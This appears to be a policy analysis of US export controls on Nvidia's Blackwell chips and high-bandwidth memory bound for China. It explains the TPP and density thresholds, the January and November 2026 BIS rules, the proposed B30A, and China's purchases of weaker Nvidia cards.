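# US options for controlling exports of Nvidia Blackwell chips and high-bandwidth memory to China

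## AI chips, their memory and the US licensing system

The United States uses export licences to control which advanced AI chips can go to China. AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built for training and running AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the best ones and has them made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Since October 2022, exporters have needed permission to send the strongest chips to China from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules. The restrictions have changed several times since then. As of December 2026, BIS will consider applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, but by default refuses applications for the newer Blackwell generation. BIS also restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, which Chinese chip designers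 such as Huawei need as much as Nvidia does.

Both restrictions are in dispute. People who favour sales argue that a ban deprives American firms of a large market and pushes Chinese buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Opponents answer that computing power is what Chinese AI developers most lack, and that American sales would supply it. The dispute is hard to resolve partly because nobody has settled what the controls are for. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, treats it as an open question whether Washington wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or only shape the conditions under which it grows. A policy that achieves one of these aims can fail at another.

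### What is inside an AI accelerator

The processor die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters, and using it mostly means multiplying large tables of these numbers by other tables. The die has thousands of small units that do these multiplications in parallel. During training, the model makes a prediction about a piece of text, and the software calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, then adjusts them all slightly. This repeats over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, by a common rule of thumb. Running a finished model, called inference, takes about two because the parameters don't need adjusting.

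The die can hold almost none of the model. An H100, Nvidia's main chip of 2023, has about 50 megabytes of shared memory on the die, while a large model fills hundreds of gigabytes. The parameters are therefore stored in HBM, and the die has to keep fetching them. For some jobs, this fetching limits the chip's speed. A model of 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of it to write one token of an answer. An H200 reads its memory at about 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it can read the model just under 70 times a second. A single user therefore can't receive more than about 70 tokens a second, however fast the die multiplies. Operators can produce more tokens in total by serving many users with each read of the model, but each user's conversation also takes up memory, which limits how many they can serve at once.

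When a chip reads a long prompt, by contrast, it can work on all the tokens at once, so the limit is how fast the die can do arithmetic. Training is closer to this than to writing answers. Roughly, arithmetic speed matters most for training and reading prompts, while memory speed matters most for writing answers, and a chip can be good at one kind of work and poor at the other.

Packaging joins the die to the memory. Each HBM stack exchanges data with the die over more than a thousand wires, far too many for an ordinary circuit board, so the manufacturer mounts the die and the stacks millimetres apart on a thin base with extremely fine wiring. This work needs its own production lines, which have been in short supply. Because packaging comes late in the process, a fault can waste a good die along with several good stacks. A country that can make plenty of dies still cannot make AI chips without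 HBM, which is why HBM has its own export rule.

### Why buyers want thousands of chips

A single accelerator is of little use for building a leading model. Meta reported that its Llama 3.1 405B model, released in 2024, took about 31 million hours of H100 time to train, which is about 3,500 years on one chip or 80 days on 16,000. One chip also has too little memory. The usual training method keeps around 16 bytes for each parameter (its value, its correction and some running averages), so a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 6.5 terabytes. That is the entire memory of about 80 H100s, before any training text is loaded.

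The chips in such a cluster have to exchange their corrections constantly, and slow links leave expensive chips idle, so buyers pay for networking as well as for chips. They can also make up for weaker chips, up to a point, by buying more of them and accepting higher power bills, more cabling and more breakdowns. Export policy therefore has to do with how many chips a buyer can get as well as which models, since a rule that stops only the best chip still lets a buyer amass the second best. Developers also don't have to own the cluster they use. Tang and Tran point out that firms can lease time on large clusters abroad without importing any chips.

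### Nvidia's generations

Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, short for graphics processing units, after their original use in video games. The ones that come up in the export debate are, in order:

- A100 (2020): the chip that the first controls shut out of China, with up to 80 gigabytes of HBM.
- H100 (2022): the first chip of the Hopper generation and the standard choice for large training runs in 2023 and 2024.
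- H200 (2024): the Hopper processor again, with 141 gigabytes of faster HBM in place of the H100's 80.
- B200 (announced in 2024): the first big Blackwell chip, in which two large dies work as one, with up to 192 gigabytes.
- B300 (2025): a stronger Blackwell, also called Blackwell Ultra, with 288 gigabytes.
- Rubin (2026): the successor to Blackwell, which uses the next type of memory, HBM4.

Nvidia has also built deliberately weakened chips for China. The best known is the H20, a Hopper chip that Tang and Tran describe as an estimated six times less powerful than the H200. It was once the most powerful chip that Chinese firms could legally get. The gap with the H200 is in arithmetic speed, which makes the H20 weak for training AI models. Nvidia kept its memory fast, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it is still fairly good at generating answers.

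Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that its main Rubin product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, had shipped. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that Vera Rubin's debut brought in $20 billion in the quarter to late October, about a sixth of the company's revenue. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, in *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*, lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius among the cloud companies already running the NVL72.

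The NVL72 is a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator that holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 conventional processors, wired to act as one computer. On 1 December Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, said that shipments had passed 1,000 racks a month. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) calculates in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that if all of them are NVL72s, this amounts to 72,000 GPUs a month and, at eight HBM4 stacks per GPU, 576,000 stacks. Nvidia also says that Rubin produces ten times as many tokens as the Blackwell generation for the same electricity, though that is probably a favourable case.

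So Blackwell, the generation that BIS withholds from China, is no longer Nvidia's newest. The H200, which BIS will consider, is two generations behind.

### How an export control works

To export Blackwell chips to China, Nvidia would start with the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of controlled item a number. AI chips fall under 3A090, with stronger chips in 3A090.a and weaker ones in 3A090.b. The class depends on measured performance, mainly a score called total processing performance. Computers that contain these chips fall under 4A090, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) falls under 3A090.c.

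A product with a number on the list needs an export licence only if the destination, the buyer or the intended use triggers the requirement. For AI chips, the main trigger is a destination in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. That group includes China, and Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose. Since November 2023, there has also been a worldwide licence requirement for controlled chips going to firms headquartered in the listed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A supplier therefore needs a licence to send these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Ireland, for example, just as it would to send them to the parent company.

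The license requirement clearly covers Shanghai, so Nvidia has to apply for a license. BIS and other agencies then review the application under either a presumption of denial, which means they refuse it unless there is a strong reason to grant it, or case-by-case review, which means they judge it on its merits. The Blackwell rack would face a presumption of denial.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January 2026 rule on the H200, kept the licence requirement but changed the review policy, two things that press coverage often confuses. It moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the exporter meets a list of conditions. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

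US approval does not guarantee a sale, because Beijing can discourage or block the imports and Nvidia can decline to sell. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story from 18 November, reports a halt in approved sales. Any estimate of the effects of a more permissive rule has to allow for both possibilities.

#### Goods made outside the United States

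Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and most HBM is made in South Korea. US law reaches them mainly through the foreign direct product rule. This rule applies US export controls to a good made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Almost every advanced chip factory depends on American design software and machines, so the rule covers nearly all advanced chips, including those designed by non-American companies. The rule would become weaker if factories learned to work without American tools.

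A foreign-made product also comes under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, known as the *de minimis* level. For goods bound for China, this is usually 25 per cent. BIS can withdraw the allowance, and did so in November 2026 for chips bound for certain data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

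The rules also bind factories that make chips to other firms' designs. When a designer without approved status orders an advanced chip, the factory must presume it is a controlled AI chip until one of a few permitted kinds of evidence shows otherwise, so a Chinese company cannot simply send its design to TSMC. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule reduced the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is headquartered.

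US rules can treat identical chips differently depending on where they ship from. The rules distinguish an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, and a transfer within a country. The more lenient review policy of January 2026 applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial.

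#### How fast BIS can change a rule

Most US agencies have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and wait before the final version takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, exempts it from these steps. The January 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published. The November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), went on public display on 16 November and took effect on 19 November, with comments open until January 2027. It is an interim final rule, meaning that the public can comment only after it takes effect. Because of an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" where older rules use "Artificial Intelligence", but the chips are the same. According to the BIS (2026) press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule and directed that it be issued.

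An administration can drop a rule just as quickly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its enforcement officers to ignore it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Because the Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms from one section of the regulations to another, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied while the new rule was not being enforced (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*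 (2026) treats the guidance as resolving an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

A data centre takes years to plan and pay for, and a chip factory takes longer. Neither Nvidia's customers nor its Chinese competitors can count on a BIS rule lasting that long, whether it permits sales or forbids them. This weakens any option whose benefits depend on companies expecting it to last, unless Congress writes it into law.

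### Chronology

- October 2022: BIS requires licences for high-end AI chips going to China, which cuts off the A100.
- October 2023: BIS redraws the performance limits and extends the requirement to Chinese-headquartered firms worldwide, with effect from 17 November.
- December 2024: BIS adds HBM to the control list.
- April to August 2025: Washington halts H20 sales, reverses itself in July and then announces a 15 per cent fee on them, as recounted by Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
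- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review and leaves Blackwell under a presumption of denial.
- May 2026: BIS confirms that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still fall under the licence requirement.
- November 2026: BIS restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

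## How the rules measure a chip and why the line falls at Blackwell

BIS applies two sets of numerical limits to AI chips bound for China. The older set determines whether a chip is on the control list and therefore needs a licence. The set from January 2026 determines whether BIS judges the application on its merits or refuses it by default. Both sets use performance figures that anyone can work out from a data sheet, and neither mentions Blackwell by name. Nvidia's B200 and B300 comfortably exceed both sets of limits.

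### Total processing performance

The main figure, total processing performance (TPP), measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that redrew the first controls, defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip could do in theory. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. Data sheets already include the 2, so in practice the calculation is the advertised trillions of operations per second times the bit length.

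Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but need less memory and simpler circuits. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so TPP tends to be the same in every format. When it differs between formats, the exporter has to use the highest value.

BIS also requires the exporter to use "dense" figures, which exclude the speedup from what Nvidia calls sparsity. Nvidia's chips can skip half of the multiplications if a model has zeros in a certain regular pattern. The number on the front of a data sheet often includes this speedup, but most models don't have the pattern.

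Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity for the H100, for example, so the dense figure is half that, 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. With 16-bit numbers, the chip does half as many operations, about 989.5 trillion, and multiplying by 16 gives 15,832 again.

### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4. The area includes only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors, so the HBM stacks don't count.

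BIS added this measure in 2023 to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100 design into quarters and sold each quarter separately. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, under the main limit of 4,800, and four would match an H100. But each quarter would still have a density of 19.4, and the TPP limit for chips that dense is only 1,600. A buyer would then need at least ten uncontrolled chips to equal one H100, and extra wiring to connect them.

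### Which chips need a licence

The 2023 rule sorts chips into the two classes on the control list as follows:

- 3A090.a, the stronger class: a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- 3A090.b, the weaker class: a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, so the 4,800 threshold narrowly covers it. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming graphics cards, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. For data-centre chips in the weaker class, the 2023 rule let exporters notify BIS and ship to China if the agency raised no objection within 25 days. BIS described this class as less powerful chips that a buyer with enough resources could still use to train large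 AI systems.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside both classes. It does about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, under the limit of 2,400. It uses the full-size Hopper die with much of the arithmetic circuitry disabled. BIS divides TPP by the area of the whole die, which gives the H20 a density of 2.9, under the limit of 3.2. The rules therefore didn't cover the chip, so BIS had to send Nvidia a letter in 2025 to require a licence for it.

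The October 2022 version of the rule covered a chip only if it was both fast at arithmetic and had fast links to other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links but no reduction in arithmetic speed. BIS dropped the link-speed condition in 2023, which brought both chips under control.

### The ceiling for case-by-case review

Under the January 2026 rule, BIS considers applications case by case if the chip has both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can exchange data with all its memory chips, whether they are HBM stacks in the same package or ordinary memory elsewhere on the board.

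The one exception is memory that the processor reaches through its links to other chips, which doesn't count if the exporter includes those links in a separate figure called interconnect bandwidth. BIS requires exporters to report that figure but sets no limit on it.

The rule doesn't explain its limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. They were probably chosen to fit AMD's MI325X, which the rule names along with the H200 as an example of a chip that qualifies. AMD lists the MI325X at about 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of roughly 20,900, and 6,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 would have qualified under much lower limits.

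### The main chips compared

Nvidia gives many of its Blackwell figures for servers of eight chips, so they have to be divided by eight. The B200 server (Nvidia, 2026) and the B300 server (Nvidia, 2025) each have 64 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or 8,000 gigabytes per second per chip. For 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia lists the B300 server at 144 and 108 quadrillion operations per second, and the lower figure is the dense one. That is 13,500 trillion per chip, which matches *NVIDIA B300*, a page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and gives a TPP of 54,000. Using the 144 by mistake would give 72,000.

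Nvidia's *DGX B300* puts the newer server's dense 4-bit speed at 1.5 times that of the older B200 server. That works out to 9,000 trillion operations per second for each B200, and a TPP of 36,000.

The only figures for the B30A are estimates from press reports, collected in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that opposes the sale. The B300 has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, and the B30A would reportedly have one die and four stacks.

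| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | On the control list by performance? | Under the January 2026 ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| B30A (reported) | 30,000 | 4,000 | Yes | No, because of TPP |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Yes | No, on both counts |
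| B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | Yes | No, on both counts |

The B30A's estimated TPP is 30,000, and how far that exceeds the limit depends on which limit is used. IFP calculates that it is more than 18 times the export threshold, which is 30,000 divided by 1,600, the limit for dense chips. It is about six times the 4,800 threshold. The 21,000 ceiling, which BIS introduced after IFP published its report, is only 30 per cent lower than the estimate.

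### How 4-bit arithmetic changes the result

The B30A fails the January test only because of its speed with 4-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* reports a launch specification of 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second for the B300, which gives a TPP of 60,000. IFP's figure of 30,000 for the B30A is half of that. Using the eight-chip server's 13,500 trillion per chip instead gives 27,000, which is also above the test's limit of 21,000.

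Half a B300 would fall under the ceiling if BIS counted only 8-bit operations, but BIS takes the highest score, so the 4-bit score applies. A B300 does 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so half a B300 does 2,250 trillion, for a score of 18,000. SemiAnalysis notes that the B300 is no faster than the B200 at 8 and 16 bits, because Nvidia improved only the 4-bit arithmetic.

Half a B200, with one die and four HBM stacks, would pass. Its TPP would be 18,000, half the B200's 36,000 at 4, 8 and 16 bits, and its bandwidth would be 4,000 gigabytes per second. The launch figures in Tom's Hardware are slightly higher, at 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for a whole B200, but half a chip would still pass, with a TPP of 20,000.

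So two chips that perform equally well at 8 and 16 bits could fall on opposite sides of the line. Half a B300 would be worth little more than half a B200 to developers training models, who have mostly used 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Four-bit numbers are more useful for running finished models, where some loss of precision does less harm. The B30A would be faster there, but only for the part of the work limited by arithmetic speed, since the two chips would have equally fast memory.

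Nvidia could also disable parts of a whole B200, as IFP mentions. It would have to switch off about 42 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity to get below 21,000. It would also have to slow the memory, for example by fitting six stacks instead of eight, which would give 6,000 gigabytes per second.

Neither design would qualify just by meeting the two numbers. BIS describes the January policy as covering chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. One of the licence conditions also caps exports to China at half of the same product's US sales, so the cap for a chip that Nvidia sells only in China would be zero. A Blackwell chip sold only in China would therefore need a change to the rule or an exception, even with a TPP of 18,000.

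### Why Blackwell counts as the frontier

#### Performance per chip

The simplest reason for a line here is the gap in the table between the MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, and the B200, with 36,000. BIS could have put the ceiling almost anywhere in between without changing much for the chips on general sale in January 2026. A B200 has 2.3 times the TPP of an H200 and 1.7 times the memory bandwidth.

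Most of that jump comes from packaging, however. Each of the B200's two dies has a TPP of 18,000, only 14 per cent more than the H200's single die. BIS adds up all the processing units in the package, so joining two dies doubles the score. This is reasonable, since the link between the dies is far faster than a link between separate chips. But it also means that Blackwell's TPP lead over Hopper is much larger per package than per die, and that a single-die version loses most of it.

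However, TPP understates Blackwell's advantage in work that can be done with 4-bit numbers. Hopper chips have no 4-bit mode, so an H200 would do this work in 8-bit mode, at 1,979 trillion operations per second. A B200 does 9,000 trillion per second at 4 bits, about 4.5 times as many. The formula gives each 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one, so the B200's TPP is only 2.3 times the H200's.

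#### Performance per dollar

Buyers of large clusters care more about the price per unit of computing power than about the speed of each chip. To estimate Nvidia's output, IFP assumes an average Blackwell price of $45,796 and an average TPP of 42,667, or about 93 TPP per $100. IFP's sales figures imply a price of about $25,000 for an H100, or 63 TPP per $100. By these estimates, Blackwell provides nearly 50% more TPP per dollar.

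The advantage depends heavily on the inputs. IFP's average of 42,667 counts the B300 at its 4-bit launch figure of 60,000. Counting it at 8 bits shrinks Blackwell's lead over the H100 to about a quarter. Comparing Blackwell instead with the H200, at the $40,000 to $55,000 IFP reports for a single card in May 2025, increases the lead to between two and three times. AI chips have been scarce, and their prices reflect buyers' willingness to pay as much as the chips' performance.

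A more basic problem with using performance per dollar to justify this line is that TPP doesn't account for price. If Nvidia sells a chip with half the performance at half the price, the chip has half the TPP but the same performance per dollar. IFP expects roughly this of the B30A, which is the main reason it considers the chip almost no downgrade at all. A TPP ceiling keeps the best-value chips from Chinese buyers only as long as those chips also have high TPP.

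#### Use by American AI developers

Another argument is that the leading American labs use Blackwell chips, so a lab in China that had them would have the same tools. This is broadly right for Nvidia's customers. IFP cites a report that Blackwell made up 80 per cent of Nvidia's 2025 sales and that H100s made up most of the rest. IFP estimates that Blackwell chips accounted for a little over 60 per cent of the computing power in Nvidia's AI chips worldwide by the end of that year.

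But Nvidia isn't the only supplier. IFP puts Nvidia's share of TSMC's advanced packaging in 2025 at 63 per cent, which is a fair proxy for its share of AI chip production. Google and Amazon design much of the rest for their own data centres, and American labs also train leading models on those chips. The argument therefore supports a performance limit that applies to every maker, as BIS's does, and gives no special reason to single out Nvidia's product line.

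#### What the president has said

Much of Blackwell's special status comes from Donald Trump, who talks about the chip by name. IFP recounts that in August 2025 he said he would not sell China the full version but might allow a weaker one, and suggested taking "30% to 50% off of it". In Shenzhen in November 2026, he said he would approve Blackwell sales "in two or three years" because Nvidia would have something better by then, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). Three years from that date would be after his term ends in January 2029.

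In early December, Trump said that two coming Nvidia chips would surpass Blackwell and that China should not have the technology. He did not name the chips, and EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026) notes that his remarks do not establish an official policy. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need for further restrictions on older Nvidia chips, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

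These statements are good evidence of what the administration would approve, since it can change the rule in a day, but they don't help much in deciding where a technical line should go. "Blackwell" is the name of a design that Nvidia uses in products with very different performance. One is the RTX Pro 6000D, a graphics card Nvidia made for China, which Chinese regulators told companies not to buy in 2025. The performance cut Trump described is also ambiguous. Cutting a B200 by 30 per cent leaves a TPP of 25,200, which is over the January ceiling, while cutting it by 50 per cent leaves 18,000, which is under it. A B300 would be over the ceiling after either cut.

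### Whether Blackwell is still the frontier

Rubin weakens the case for the present line. Nvidia's preliminary figures for the chip are 35,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second and 22,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The first figure gives a TPP of 140,000, which is 2.6 times a B300's and almost nine times an H200's.

In January 2026, when the B300 was Nvidia's best chip, BIS set the ceiling at 39 per cent of the B300's TPP. The same percentage of Rubin's TPP is about 54,400, just above the B300's 54,000. If BIS wanted only to keep China as far behind Nvidia's best product as it did in January, it could now consider applications for the B300. Memory bandwidth would not rule this out, because the B300 has little more than a third of Rubin's.

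That calculation treats a chip as the frontier from the day it ships, but data centres take longer to change over. At the 1,000 racks a month that Nvidia reported on 1 December, Rubin shipments would take about a year to add as much computing power as IFP attributes to the Blackwell chips sold in 2025 alone. Nvidia also kept selling Blackwell through 2026. Unless Rubin shipments speed up greatly, Blackwell will probably provide most of the computing power in Nvidia's installed chips well into 2027. An American lab with a mixture of the two is less than 2.6 times ahead of a Chinese lab that has only B300s.

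A B300 is also just as fast after Rubin comes out as before. For someone worried about what Chinese developers or the Chinese military could do with the chips, as BIS was in its 2023 rule, the relevant comparison is between the B300 and the chips China could otherwise get. On IFP's figures, the B300 has more than four times the TPP of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025. By this standard, progress in Chinese chips would make the restriction on Blackwell pointless, but Rubin's release would not.

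Whether Blackwell is still the frontier depends on which gap the policy is meant to protect. Advocates of sales can fairly argue that the American lead over a China with Blackwell would be larger now than a year ago, and advocates of denial that China would still gain nearly as much from getting the chips.

### Whether a limit on each chip limits a cluster

TPP measures a single chip and doesn't limit how many a buyer can have, so a buyer who can't get B300s can buy more H200s instead. Matching 10,000 B300s takes about 22,700 H200s at 8-bit arithmetic, or about 34,100 by TPP at 4-bit arithmetic.

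US export rules include a measure for whole computers, adjusted peak performance, which adds up the performance of a machine's processors. When a commenter asked in 2023 how this fitted with the new AI chip limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that the AI entries are based on the performance of a single chip. A limit on whole machines would also leave a gap, because a buyer can connect any number of them after delivery. A single chip has a fixed performance that a laboratory can test before the chip leaves the country.

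The per-chip limit mainly raises the cost of computing power rather than capping it, because buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, in clusters that cost more to build and run. The extra cost depends on how far the permitted chip lags behind the leading ones. IFP estimates that a B30A cluster would cost only about 20 per cent more than an equally powerful B300 cluster, because the B30A is half of a B300 in almost every respect, including price. Matching 10,000 Rubin chips would take about 88,000 H200s, a much heavier burden even for a rich company. If the ceiling stays at 21,000, that burden will grow with each new generation of chips.

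The 2.3 H200s that equal one B200 use about 14 HBM stacks, at six per chip, while the B200 uses eight. When memory and packaging are scarce, a limit on each chip's performance can therefore also restrict total computing power. If supply is plentiful, the total depends on how many chips BIS licenses, which TPP does not determine.

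## The proposed downgraded Blackwell for China

Nvidia has been trying to sell China a weakened Blackwell since the spring of 2025. The most ambitious version was the B30A, with about half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. The White House reportedly refused it in November 2025, and BIS would still refuse it by default under the January 2026 rule. All public information about its specifications and price comes from press reports, most of which cite unnamed sources.

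### The H20 as a precedent

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, as did any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing six days later and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect.

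The US government reversed its position on H20 sales to China in July. At a press conference on 11 August, Donald Trump said the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales, after first asking for 20. The legal basis was doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging for licence applications. Nvidia said at the end of August that the government had not yet put the arrangement into a regulation.

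By then Beijing was the bigger obstacle. *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance sought reassurance that Nvidia was processing their H20 orders while regulators strongly discouraged them from buying. In their letters, officials objected especially to using the H20 for sensitive government work, according to Briefly's *Beijing demands Chinese tech terminate Nvidia orders*. Nvidia later reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter to late October 2025.

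IFP offers two possible explanations for Beijing's behaviour. Regulators may have wanted to push companies towards Chinese chips, or they may have turned down a weak chip to get a better one, the B30A, in negotiations with Washington. If they were holding out for a better chip, offering China a slightly better one each time it refuses would reward the refusals.

### From Trump's remark to the refusal

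At the same press conference in August, Trump suggested downgrading a Blackwell by 30 to 50 per cent, describing the result as "somewhat enhanced — in a negative way". Eight days later, Reuters reported that Nvidia was already working on such a chip, tentatively named the B30A.

The B30A would have one die and four HBM stacks, half as many of each as the B300, so it would be easy for Nvidia to build. IFP points out that Nvidia would need few changes to its existing designs and could shift production between the two chips, depending on demand and on whether the US government approved the exports.

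The reported figures differ. IFP also links to a Tom's Hardware story about a "B30" with 80 per cent of the performance of a standard Blackwell. This could be the same chip compared with a different Blackwell. Half a B300 has a TPP of 27,000 to 30,000, depending on which Nvidia figure is used, and that is 75 to 83 per cent of a B200's 36,000.

Alibaba and ByteDance were willing to pay as much as $24,000 for a B30A, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Planned Latest China AI GPU Will Sell Like Hot Cakes*, which draws on Reuters. That was about twice the price of an H20, for more than twelve times the TPP.

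Trump said before his meeting with Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025 that he expected to discuss Blackwell, and said afterwards that they hadn't. The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials had argued against it. In early November, The Information reported that the White House had told other agencies it would not let Nvidia sell the B30A, and that Nvidia was reworking the design in the hope that the White House would change its mind. A month later Trump allowed the H200 instead. ByteDance and Alibaba promptly asked Nvidia about buying it, according to TechNode's *NVIDIA's H200 wins approval but its entry into China remains uncertain* (2025).

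The B30A's prospects had not improved by the end of 2026. Trump spoke in November of approving Blackwell sales in two or three years, but Congress was moving against such sales. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December about the smuggling of Nvidia chips, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accusing Nvidia of putting profit ahead of national security. Nvidia had also stopped shipping even the chips it had licences for. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story.

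### The Blackwell cards that China can buy

Nvidia also pursued a much weaker Blackwell for China that wouldn't need a licence. Reuters (2025) reported in May that a cheaper Blackwell chip for China was coming, and in September Nvidia began shipping the RTX Pro 6000D, a cut-down workstation graphics card with ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. Briefly gives its speed as about 581 trillion 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,324, just under the control list's lower limit of 2,400.

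CP24's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025) reports that JPMorgan forecast production of 1.5 million RTX6000D cards in the second half of 2025 and Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to have 2 million in the pipeline, but that big Chinese companies were less keen. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands before China's internet regulator told them to stop testing the card and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). This order went further than Beijing's earlier guidance on the H20, as The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases* notes.

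A year later Nvidia tried again with the RTX Pro 5500, another Blackwell workstation card. It has 84 gigabytes of graphics memory and as many processing cores as Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090 (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*). Chinese companies can buy it without a US licence. It presumably qualifies for the exemption for chips that Nvidia neither designs nor markets for data centres. If so, its TPP is below 4,800, less than a sixth of the B30A's.

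This time Beijing seemed more willing to allow the purchases. The industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many cards they planned to buy, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million cards at a total list price of over $35 billion, or roughly $12,000 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

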